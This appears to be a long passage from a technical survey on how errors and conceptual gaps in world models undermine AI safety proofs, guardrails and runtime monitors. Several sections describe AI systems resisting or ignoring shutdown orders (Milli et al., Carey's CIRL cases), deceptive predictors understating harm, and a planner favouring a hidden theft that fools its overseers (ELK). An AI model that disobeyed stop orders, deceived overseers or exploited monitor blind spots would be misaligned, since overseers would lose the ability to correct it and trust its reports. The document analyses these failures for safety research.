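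Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that improves a policy by trial and error, has a counterpart called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced it. At each step the policy earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a discount factor γ. A policy's value is its expected total, which can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), a number that also serves as the effective horizon in steps. Let ε now be the largest amount by which the model and the world can disagree about the probability of any event at the next step, and ρ the largest error in the expected reward. Then the value of any policy in the model differs from its value in the world by at most

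ρ/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

Mispredicting one step reduces immediate reward by at most ρ. It also puts a share ε of the probability on the wrong states, which reduces later reward by at most γε/(1 − γ). Both losses can recur at every step, discounted each time by γ, and summing the series divides both terms by 1 − γ.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that this sum eventually misplaces more than 100 percent of the probability. They track instead the share on which model and world still agree. After t steps it is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, the same expression as in the bound for proofs. Their corrected limit is

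1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

and they show with a two-state example that no smaller limit holds in general. In a version of the example for the cart, a working cart earns 1 per step and a broken one earns nothing ever again. The model predicts that a working cart keeps working, but in reality it breaks down with probability 0.001 at each step.

| Discount factor γ | Value in the model | Value in the world | Error | Limit from the original lemma |
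|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 91 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 9,091 | 99,990 |

At the longest horizon, a model that is right 999 times in 1,000 overstates the policy's value elevenfold. The original lemma allows an error ten times larger than the greatest possible value, so it gives no information at that horizon.

The lemma applies to both verification and training. If the reward is a score for staying safe, the lemma limits how far a verifier's estimate can be from the truth. For training, Lobel and Parr derive that the policy that is best in the model falls short, in the real world, of the policy that is best there by at most twice that limit, since the model may overrate the first and underrate the second. Both results depend on the same ε, so if the real error is ten times what the engineers assumed, the assurances about the proof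 and the training both weaken.

### When an optimizer finds the errors

In the simulation lemma, ε is the worst error over all states and actions, so the lemma holds for every policy, including one that an optimizer picked because the model overestimates its performance. But nobody can measure that worst error. Engineers usually measure an average error on recorded data, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that starts from this average. The average reflects the situations that the data-collecting policy met, which may differ from those the policy meets after training changes it.

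Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans, and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of being overrated by the model enough to put it first. The chance that at least one plan is overrated this much is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent, and if any are, the planner chooses one of them. The error rate is therefore 0.1 percent for a plan picked at random but 63 percent for the plan the planner chooses. With 10,000 plans, the latter rises to over 99.99 percent. A verifier that uses the same model will usually approve the chosen plan, because it overrates that plan too.

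The value of ε therefore depends on which states the optimizer leads the policy to visit, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that nearly every imperfect model is exploitable, meaning that some policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the world. If designers can adjust a policy's action probabilities slightly in any direction, the only exceptions are models that rank all policies exactly as the world does and cases where all policies have equal value in the model or in the world. In the proof, if a small adjustment to a policy raises its value in the model and lowers it in the world, the policies before and after the adjustment form a reversed pair. If no policy has such an adjustment, the two values rise and fall together, and the rankings are identical. Reversed pairs also exist among nearly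 optimal policies, so considering only those does not help.

The theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions, and it counts a reversal of any size, so on its own it is a weak reason for alarm. The paper also asks when large reversals are impossible. Let κ be the largest reversal a designer will tolerate, measured in units of one step's full reward. No reversal exceeds κ as long as the effective horizon is at most

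½ [(1 + κ) + √((1 − κ)² + 4κ/ε)],

which is roughly √(κ/ε). With κ at 1 and ε at 0.001, that is about 33 steps, or 1.6 seconds for the cart. A designer who wants to double the horizon must cut the model's error to about a quarter.

Since Lobel and Parr's limit is already tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a better way to train simulators. It frames training as a game against the policy, so the simulator must be accurate where an optimizer would go. This targets the right errors, but developers still need real data about those places.

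### A guardrail that weighs many theories

A verifier can also avoid relying on one model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that keeps many theories of the world, estimates how likely each action is to cause harm before it is taken, and blocks the action if the risk is too high. One of the theories is assumed to be correct, but the guardrail doesn't know which. A majority vote fails when the correct theory is in the minority. Using the highest harm estimate from any theory is safe, but a single implausible theory could then block every action. The guardrail therefore weights each theory's estimate by how plausible the theory is.

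The weights come from Bayes' rule. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ), and its weight after the data, w(τ), is proportional to P(τ) times the probability that τ gave to those data. Write h(τ) for the probability of harm that τ assigns to the proposed action, and let the cautious theory c be the one with the largest product of w and h. The true theory τ* is one of the candidates, so

w(τ*) h(τ*) ≤ w(c) h(c), and therefore h(τ*) ≤ [w(c)/w(τ*)] h(c).

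If the observations are independent draws from the true theory, its weight tends to 1, and from some point on no other theory has a higher weight. The ratio in brackets is then at most 1, so the real risk is no higher than the cautious theory's estimate. The theorem gives no way to determine when that point has been reached.

A robot's observations are not independent draws, because its own actions affect what it sees next. For this case Bengio and colleagues use the fact that 1/w(τ*) never rises on average while τ* generates the data. They liken it to a share price from which no one can expect to profit. The probability that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting level is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, w(τ*) never drops below δP(τ*), and

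h(τ*) ≤ [largest value of w(τ) h(τ)] / [δ P(τ*)].

If the true theory τ* has a prior weight P(τ*) of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the guardrail has to multiply the largest weighted estimate of harm by 2,000, which often gives a "probability" above 1. A tighter version uses the highest estimate of harm among the theories that are still plausible. A theory is still plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it, where α must be smaller than δP(τ*).

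Every step requires P(τ*) to be above zero. If the true theory has zero prior weight, w(τ*) stays at zero after every observation, because Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it. The first inequality then reduces to the cautious theory's weighted alarm being at least zero, and the second divides by zero.

The researchers built a game with ten levers to test the guardrails. A hidden ten-bit pattern sets each lever's average reward, so there are 1,024 theories, all with equal prior weight. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the player's profit conflicts with its safety. Each game lasted at most 25 moves, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

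One guardrail used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have. It almost eliminated explosions when it blocked every action above a small risk, but it failed often with the limit at 10 percent, because 25 moves at that risk give a 93 percent chance of an explosion. A guardrail that averaged over all the theories also prevented explosions at strict limits but allowed many at looser ones, and the player generally earned less with it than with the first guardrail. The plausible-theories guardrail depended heavily on α, blocking nearly every action when α was close to zero and so few when α was close to 1 that the machine often exploded. A 95 percent guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and at such values the guardrail blocks almost every action. At larger values of α, it usually underestimated the harm of actions whose true risk was 50 percent.

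The true pattern was always among the 1,024 theories, so the game tested caution under uncertainty but not the case where every theory is wrong.

### What a Bayesian learner believes when the truth is missing

A world model is misspecified when the true description of the world is not among the hypotheses the system can consider. Bengio and colleagues note that the learner's weight then concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. Relative entropy measures how much lower the log probability a theory assigns to the data is, on average, than the log probability the true description assigns. The learner becomes certain of the best available predictor, even though that predictor may be a poor guide to danger.

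Suppose the cart's engineers give it three theories with equal prior weights, under which braking fails in 0.1, 1 or 10 percent of runs, regardless of the aisle. In fact, braking always fails when the aisle has just been mopped, which happens in one run in a hundred, and never fails otherwise. The 1 percent theory predicts the record best. After a thousand runs, the odds favoring it over the 0.1 percent theory are typically more than a million to one, and the odds favoring it over the 10 percent theory are far higher. In a mopped aisle, the guardrail therefore puts the risk at 1 percent even though a crash is certain.

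Taking the most cautious plausible theory does not help, because no theory on the list connects mopping with braking. More data makes matters worse, because the 10 percent theory has enough weight at first to keep the guardrail cautious but has none after a thousand successful predictions. A policy trained on the same three theories will also treat mopped and dry aisles alike, so the guardrail's estimate and the learned behavior fail in the same aisle for the same reason.

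*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the assumption that the prior contains the truth "realizability", and describes a guarantee for Bayesian learning that holds without it. If predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, a learner that starts with weight p on a theory never falls more than log(1/p) behind that theory's total score, even if every theory is false. But this bound covers only the total, and a theory can score very well overall while being wrong about one case in a hundred.

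In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to make Scientist AI's set of theories so large that the truth can't be missing. Their formal argument requires at least one model in the set to be correct. They support this requirement by allowing models of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, so the set certainly includes a theory of wet floors. But their prior favors short descriptions exponentially, so a long theory starts with very little weight. Under a prior that halves with each extra bit, a theory that takes 100 bits to state starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. The harm bound from the 2024 paper divides by that weight, so it would be useless.

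The new theorem instead bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that understates harm in a coordinated way, as a deceptive system would. This probability is at most C × R, where R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any one level of training loss before training begins, and C is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. The argument for a small C is that training does not reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers. The argument for a small R is that a harmful plan needs many matching errors, which random initialization rarely produces.

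This theorem takes both its training target and its measure of danger from the Bayesian posterior, meaning the system's ideal beliefs given its data. If that posterior doesn't reflect what mopping does, a predictor that sends the cart into the wet aisle counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues put honest mistakes from too little data or computing power outside the theorem's scope, and write that it leaves open whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards. The same predictor also acts as the guardrail, so one cause can make both fail. The theorem gives reason to worry less about one such cause, a system that deceives its overseers, but does not address the other, a gap in the data. An earlier paper on the same design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), recommends averaging the probability of harm over all plausible interpretations of an instruction. That guards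 against choosing arbitrarily between two good explanations, but only if the dangerous one is among those considered.

Another response is to let each hypothesis describe the world only partially. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) replaces single probability distributions with imprecise beliefs, which are convex sets of distributions, and uses the worst-case expected value over the set. A model is true if the world's actual behavior always lies inside the set, so several models can be true at once. A true model is therefore a sound over-approximation in a form that a learner can use. For example, "Braking is between 1 and 4 m/s²" is a true model of the mopped warehouse even if it leaves out mops. The work belongs to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decisions for agents whose hypotheses can't fully describe the world.

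*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the first working agent of this type. The agent updates a set of imprecise hypotheses and picks the action with the best worst case. In an environment with uncertainty that no one can assign probabilities to, its worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best available choice, was lower than that of ordinary reinforcement learners. So far it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, which excludes the cart. The approach is still attractive because it makes the learned behavior cautious as well as the proof. A cart that learned this way would brake at 2.1 m by itself. On ice, where the deceleration is lower than any of its hypotheses allows, both its guarantee and its behavior would again fail.

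### One missing feature and the order to stop

People can stop a machine whose world model is wrong if it obeys an order to stop. Some researchers hoped that a robot learning what its owner wants would obey, because while it is unsure, it should treat the order as evidence that stopping is best. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows when this is true.

In the model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and only the human knows the weights. The robot estimates them from past orders and takes the action that is best according to that estimate. If it has the right features and uses its average belief about the weights, it never does worse on average than a robot that obeys blindly. It obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational.

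Suppose the cart's owner cares about two features, packages delivered (weight 1) and danger to workers (weight −5). The designers included only packages delivered. Near a worker, the cart can drive on, stop or turn back.

| Action near a worker | Packages | Danger | True value | Value by the cart's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 1 | 1 | −4 | 2.4 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn back | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2.4 |

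The last column assumes that the owner has given 100 orders, 90 to drive in clear aisles and 10 to stop near workers. The cart models the owner as slightly erratic, picking each order with a probability proportional to e raised to the order's value. A weight of about 2.4 on packages makes these 100 orders most likely. With that weight, the cart calculates that driving on is best, so it ignores the order to stop.

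More orders to stop don't teach the cart to stop. If half of the 100 orders are stops, the estimated weight falls to 0.8, because the cart can only conclude that its owner cares less about deliveries. Driving on beats stopping if the weight is positive, and turning back beats stopping if it is negative, so stopping can never be strictly best. This is an instance of a lemma that Milli and colleagues prove using three actions with the same pattern. The owner here is perfectly rational, so the theorem would guarantee obedience if the cart had the right features. One missing feature has both made the learned values wrong and removed the guarantee of shutdown.

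In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that simply obeyed. Extra, irrelevant features made robots more obedient, and these robots still outperformed ones that simply obeyed. So a designer who is unsure which features matter should include extra ones. Missing features also hurt performance in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). A Bayesian learner that modeled only two of three relevant features got worse as people gave it more preferences, because it interpreted them in terms of those two features. With all three features, it did at least as well as the study's proposed method.

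In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2018) examined cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows. He constructed scenarios in which programmers' errors in the reward function remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, rather than on the whole system of learned values. This applies directly to guaranteed safe AI, because Dalrymple and colleagues list the CIRL game as a possible source of safety specifications. A proof that a system is beneficial inside the game would rely on the same features as the system's learning.

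Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses the weights under which the orders are most likely should follow nearly any first order, since some set of weights almost always makes that order the best choice. The robot obeys its first ten orders blindly and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had that order come first. If it often wouldn't have, this suggests that features are missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, the test helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. The cart would pass the test if its first ten orders all came in clear aisles, where packages alone explain the orders.

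### A learning rule built from its own proof

In the 1980s, control engineers found that their stability proofs shared an assumption of this kind. An adaptive controller tunes its own settings while it runs, and by 1980 theorists had proved that several such controllers were stable. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these controllers could become unstable when the model left out even minor dynamics of the real system.

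The theory assumed a simple machine, or "plant", whose output y responds to the control signal u at the rate

dy/dt = −y + 2u.

The engineer wants y to follow a command r in the way a reference signal m does, where dm/dt = −3m + 3r. The controller sets u = k₁r − k₂y, and gains of k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 1 would do the job perfectly. It doesn't know these numbers, so it learns from the error e = y − m by the rule

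dk₁/dt = −g e r and dk₂/dt = g e y,

where g is a positive learning rate. To prove stability, take the quantity

V = e²/2 + [(k₁ − 1.5)² + (k₂ − 1)²]/g.

V's rate of change contains several terms with unknown signs, but the learning rule makes them cancel exactly, leaving dV/dt = −3e². V can therefore never grow, so the error and the gains stay bounded. Theorists chose the learning rule to make these terms cancel, but they cancel only if the plant responds as the first equation describes.

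Rohrs and colleagues gave the plant a little extra lag. In control notation, where s stands for taking a rate of change, the assumed plant is 2/(s + 1) and theirs was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

For slow signals the second factor is almost exactly 1, so ordinary tests might well miss it, but it greatly changes the response to fast signals. The assumed plant is stable for any positive feedback gain k₂, while the real one becomes unstable once k₂ passes about 17. At that limit it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which its output lags its input by exactly half a cycle.

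They then simulated the controller with the command

r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t).

The plant couldn't follow the fast part of the command, so the error never vanished and the learning rule kept adjusting. The feedback gain drifted upward until the loop became unstable. A constant command with a small, persistent disturbance at the same frequency also made the loop unstable, but more slowly.

The example is harsh, since the command varies about five times faster than the reference signal can respond, and a careful engineer would filter out such a command. Control theorists later found modifications that restore stability, such as pausing the adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise, but these need some bound on what the model leaves out. Of all the results here, this is the clearest case of both safeguards failing from one cause. The proof stopped applying, and the learned gains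 made the loop unstable, whereas the same plant would have remained stable with fixed gains of 1.5 and 1.

### What a monitor can recover

All of these guarantees require a model to be right in advance about everything that might happen. Runtime monitors require less. The monitors for ground robots are based on ModelPlex, a method presented in *ModelPlex: Verified Runtime Validation of Verified Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016). ModelPlex starts from a proof that the model cannot reach an unsafe state. It then derives from the model a formula in ordinary arithmetic that relates one set of sensor readings to the next, and proves that if the formula is true, the model allows that transition.

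As long as the formula has been true at every step, the real run is one of the runs that the proof covers, so the system has been safe up to now. The model can be badly wrong about other situations, because the formula has to hold only on the path the system actually took, whereas a bound of the other kind needs ε to hold everywhere. A second kind of monitor checks each of the controller's decisions before it reaches the motors, and substitutes a safe action if the proof doesn't cover the decision. This works for learned policies as well as hand-written code. A third kind looks ahead, and intervenes if a deviation of a stated size during the next cycle could make it impossible to keep the system safe.

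Sensors are noisy, so a practical monitor needs some tolerance, and the proof has to allow for it. If the cart's monitor accepts a speed that is off by 0.02 m/s after each 0.05-second cycle, it will accept braking at 3.6 m/s² instead of 4, which increases the stopping distance from 0.5 m to 0.56 m. The original rule leaves exactly 0.5 m for braking after the reaction time, so the cart could hit the shelf even though every check passed, unless the engineers had done the proof for 3.6 m/s².

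Compliance at one step also doesn't guarantee compliance at the next, so on the wet floor the alarm would come too late. The monitor compares sensor readings with the model's variables, so it misses false readings that fit the model and hazards for which the model has no variable, such as the glass door. It also can't detect a bad specification, because the system's behavior may match the model perfectly and still cause a harm that the specification omits.

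*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) brought monitors into training. While the readings agree with the verified model, the learner may choose only among actions that the proof permits. This keeps it safe during and after training, and it can still learn which of the safe actions works best. Once the readings depart from the model, the guarantee lapses and the learner may try other actions, since the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the permitted ones. Training and proof deliberately share a model, and the design relies on the monitor to detect when that model is wrong.

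*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by the same two researchers, gives the learner several models. The learner may take only actions that are safe in all of them, and it discards any model that an observation contradicts. It stays safe if at least one of the models is accurate. The Bayesian guardrail has a similar condition, but uses prior weights instead of a list. The safety guarantee therefore fails if every model on the list shares the same error.

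Recent work tries to rely less on a model verified in advance. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Florent Delgrange, 2026) observes that current methods for verification during learning either assume an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need equations for the full dynamics, or don't scale to large problems. Delgrange proposes that the verifier continually estimate how far the learned model can be trusted in each part of the environment. One starting point is safe policy improvement, which keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. So far, this method works mainly in small settings and needs a lot of data.

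In Delgrange's example, a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a promising shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that tracks how much data supports each prediction could mark the route as uncertified and keep the robot out, even if no one had thought of forklifts. This would catch many of the errors that optimization exploits, because they tend to occur where data is thin. The approach is a research agenda rather than a tested system, and it would struggle with the mopped aisle. The cart has driven down that aisle hundreds of times with a sensor that can't tell wet from dry, so the verifier would find plenty of data to support a prediction that the wet aisle is safe.

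## When the model's concepts do not match the world

The cart's model has no variable for water, but a proof that covers braking of 1 to 4 m/s² still holds in the mopped aisle, because water affects the cart's safety only by changing how hard it can brake. If the model's range is too narrow, the error is one of degree, and widening the range fixes it.

An error of ontology, such as the missing category for glass doors, is harder to repair and may not cause a wrong prediction. Suppose the cart parks beside a wall when idle and blocks a fire exit. Its model has a category for walls but none for exits. The model predicts the cart's position perfectly, so no range needs widening and a runtime monitor finds no mismatch. The cart touches nothing, so the specification holds. The simulator's reward depends only on deliveries and collisions, so training doesn't discourage parking there.

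The model describes a real situation x as φ(x), so a specification ψ in the model's terms gives x the value ψ(φ(x)). Suppose x is a cart blocking an exit, y is a cart beside a plain wall, and φ(x) = φ(y). Then every specification ψ gives x and y the same value, and so does any reward that the simulator computes from φ. The engineers could forbid parking beside any wall, but their reason for doing so would involve the concept they lack. Real systems have had such gaps, including a self-driving car whose software had no rule for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

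### The diamond maximizer

The standard illustration is from *Diamond maximizer*, where Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. In a companion article, *ontology identification*, he explains why the problem is still hard.

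The article starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computer program that might explain how its actions lead to its observations. A program that predicts the agent's webcam images well may contain a detailed simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it. If programmers rewarded pictures of diamonds instead, the agent would put pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

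Suppose the programmers allow only hypotheses in a format they understand, universes made of classical atoms. Each carbon atom carries the label 6 and a list of its neighbors, and the utility function measures diamond by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. The real universe runs on nuclear and quantum physics, so the simplest allowed hypothesis that fits the agent's observations is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent would then try to maximize diamonds in the imaginary universe that houses this computer, and it isn't obvious what the agent would do in the real one.

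Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers a system that does adopt nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic objects called atoms, so the utility function finds no carbon and gives every outcome the same value. Suppose the system gives the nuclear model a probability of 0.999999 and the old atomic model the rest, and that by the atomic model one plan makes 1,000 more diamonds than another. The difference in expected utility is

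0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001.

The system chooses between the plans based only on a theory that it considers almost certainly false. Yudkowsky points out that a system behaves identically whether it gives quark-based universes zero probability or gives them all the same utility. A goal with the wrong ontology is therefore as damaging as a misspecified prior.

A safety specification can fail in the same way. If it forbids a certain arrangement of atoms, and the new model contains no atoms, then no outcome in the new model violates it, so a verifier would pass every plan.

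The obvious fix is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and reports that nobody has a general formula for it, even one that assumes unlimited computing power. Rebinding is difficult partly because it can require a decision about values. Carbon-14 has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and programmers who had never heard of neutrons would not have decided whether it counts as carbon. He compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have only some of the parts and abilities of human minds. The agent could ask its programmers, but only if it can still identify them in a model that no longer contains atoms.

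The problem is more likely to arise when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds, which would happen much sooner than a discovery of new physics. Soares expects a solution to require a better understanding of models with several levels, because people describe their goals in terms of everyday objects rather than particles.

### Translating a goal between models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduced the idea of an ontological crisis, in which an agent replaces its model and its goal no longer makes sense. The paper also proposed a way to translate the goal into the new model.

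His method applies to models with finitely many states. For each action, a matrix T contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A contains the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model's matrices are T₀ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ and A₁. The method looks for a translation matrix, here called F, that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

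A program searches for F together with a matrix G that translates in the other direction. If both are good, predicting in the new model should give the same result as translating to the old model, predicting there and translating back. In symbols, GT₀F should be close to T₁ for every action, and FT₁G close to T₀. The sensor predictions should match too, so A₀F should be close to A₁ and A₁G close to A₀. The program measures each mismatch by relative entropy and looks for the F and G that minimize the total.

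De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. The agent can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches found this F:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
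| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave square 4 a utility of 1 and the others 0. After translation, new square 5 has a utility of 1 and the others 0, so the agent still goes to the right end.

A safety specification translates less well. Suppose the old one forbade square 3 because of a loose shelf above it. According to the table, new square 4 is forbidden and new square 3 is 49.6 percent forbidden. A worst-case property must either forbid a square or allow it. An engineer could forbid both squares to be safe, but the method doesn't specify this.

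De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The search also got stuck in several different solutions, so he took the best of ten. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) says much work remains to determine when a model's answers still hold after the number of its variables changes.

A deeper limit is that the method preserves the old model's distinctions but cannot add any, because every translated utility is an average of old ones. Suppose the cart's engineers install a new model that distinguishes exits from walls. A cart blocking an exit has the same scanner readings and movement as a cart beside a plain wall, so the best translation treats the two as the same old state. The translated specification therefore permits both, even though the new model distinguishes them.

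### What people's values refer to

Human concepts can also fail to match the world. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* starts from the fact that people mostly care about latent variables, which they infer rather than observe. For example, they want other people, including those they will never meet, to be happy and not just look happy. But "happy" is a variable in a person's model of the world, and some variables in such models refer to nothing real, as when someone who believes in ghosts wants them to be happy.

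An AI system that uses the human's model of the world may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the things the human cares about. Wentworth's problem is to determine what it means for a person's latent variables to point to things in the world, and which things, if any, they point to.

He gives an example of how training can go wrong as a result. An AI system shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In some of these worlds a genocide is happening in a distant country, but only a few of the pictures show mass graves, usually in news reports. The person ranks the worlds in those pictures low and doesn't notice the genocide in the others. The system learns to avoid worlds in which mass graves appear in the news, so it comes to prefer a world with an unreported genocide to one with a reported genocide.

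### The vault with a fake screen

A thought experiment shows how the same gap could defeat a proof. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A learned model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a planner searches for actions that lead to highly rated ones. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake screen in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, so the planner would not favor actions that actually protect the diamond over this sequence.

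To predict that video correctly, the model must in some sense represent the fake screen. The owners therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the model's internal state. They train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also be right in harder ones.

Training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds the part of the AI's model that corresponds to the diamond and reports on that. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two reporters give identical answers in the simple cases.

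Suppose the owners also want a proof. Their specification requires the diamond to stay in the room, and the verifier uses the reporter to check this in each predicted future.

| Predicted event | People's rating of the video | Specification checked by a human simulator | Specification checked by a direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | High | Holds | Holds |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Low | Violated | Violated |
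| The thief takes the diamond behind a fake screen | High | Holds | Violated |

With a human simulator, the reward and the proof both depend on what a person would believe, so neither detects the hidden theft. With a direct translator, the proof would reject a plan that the reward favors. Whether the owners have one safeguard or two depends on which reporter they have, and they can't determine that from the training data.

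If people ever mislabel a case in the training data, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator, because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider penalizing complex reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But a direct translator has to locate human concepts inside the AI's model, and if that model is large enough, locating them could be even more complex. Penalizing computing time has a similar problem. If the AI's model has 10¹³ variables, the translator may need to check a great many of them to answer almost any question.

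Another proposal is to favor reporters that rely on early steps of the prediction, before the model has predicted the final video. This can fail if a careful thief tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. The model can then predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it predicts whether the diamond is gone. A reporter trained to rely on early steps would therefore report that the diamond is safe.

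These arguments are deliberately pessimistic. The research method is to look for any plausible case in which a strategy fails, so a counterexample does not show how often the strategy would fail. Researchers have since tested how well such knowledge can be elicited from real networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the report, ARC is unsure whether ontology identification makes up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining problem. *Implications of automated ontology identification* adds that if finding the right concepts requires an understanding of human values, it is unclear how a small set of answers to factual questions could supply that understanding.

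### Reasons to expect matching concepts

All these problems would be easier to solve if AI systems used roughly the same concepts as people. Wentworth thinks some concepts are not arbitrary. The pattern people call "tree" occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien or an AI with a very different model of the world could notice the same pattern, because the pattern is useful for prediction.

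Research on natural latents makes this idea precise. Suppose an observer can tell whether a tree is an oak from its leaves alone or from its acorns alone. Suppose also that an AI's model contains some variable L, in whatever terms, such that anyone who knows L learns nothing more about the acorns from the leaves. Then L must determine whether the tree is an oak. Given L, the answers from the leaves and the acorns are statistically independent, yet they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither can vary. So the AI's model must contain the concept of an oak in some form.

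The argument covers concepts that show up in several places at once, but many dangers don't. The cart's laser scanner cannot distinguish an exit from a wall, and the thief's fake screen works by removing the evidence of the theft from everything people can see.

A broader conjecture, the Platonic representation hypothesis, holds that neural networks with different designs and training data come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If this is true, it would be easier to reuse one translation across many systems. But the networks may still represent the world differently from people, and some of their similarity may come from gaps in the data they share.

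The strongest theorem on this side comes from Google DeepMind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good enough at many multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody built a world model into it. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another given state. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent succeeds at every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, then an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

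√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent choices. For instance, the cart could first turn left and succeed if its wheels skid at most k times in the next n brakings, or first turn right and succeed if they skid more than k times. A competent cart chooses the turn that is more likely to lead to success. As the observer raises k, the cart switches from right to left near the typical number of skids in n brakings. Dividing the value of k at the switch by n gives an estimate of the probability of a skid.

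Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had mastered.

The bound is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.001 it is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could be competent by this standard without having learned that the event can happen. To lower that bound to 0.001, the agent would have to master goals more than 2,200 steps deep. A less than perfect agent need not learn every rare transition, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, but worst-case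 properties often depend on those transitions.

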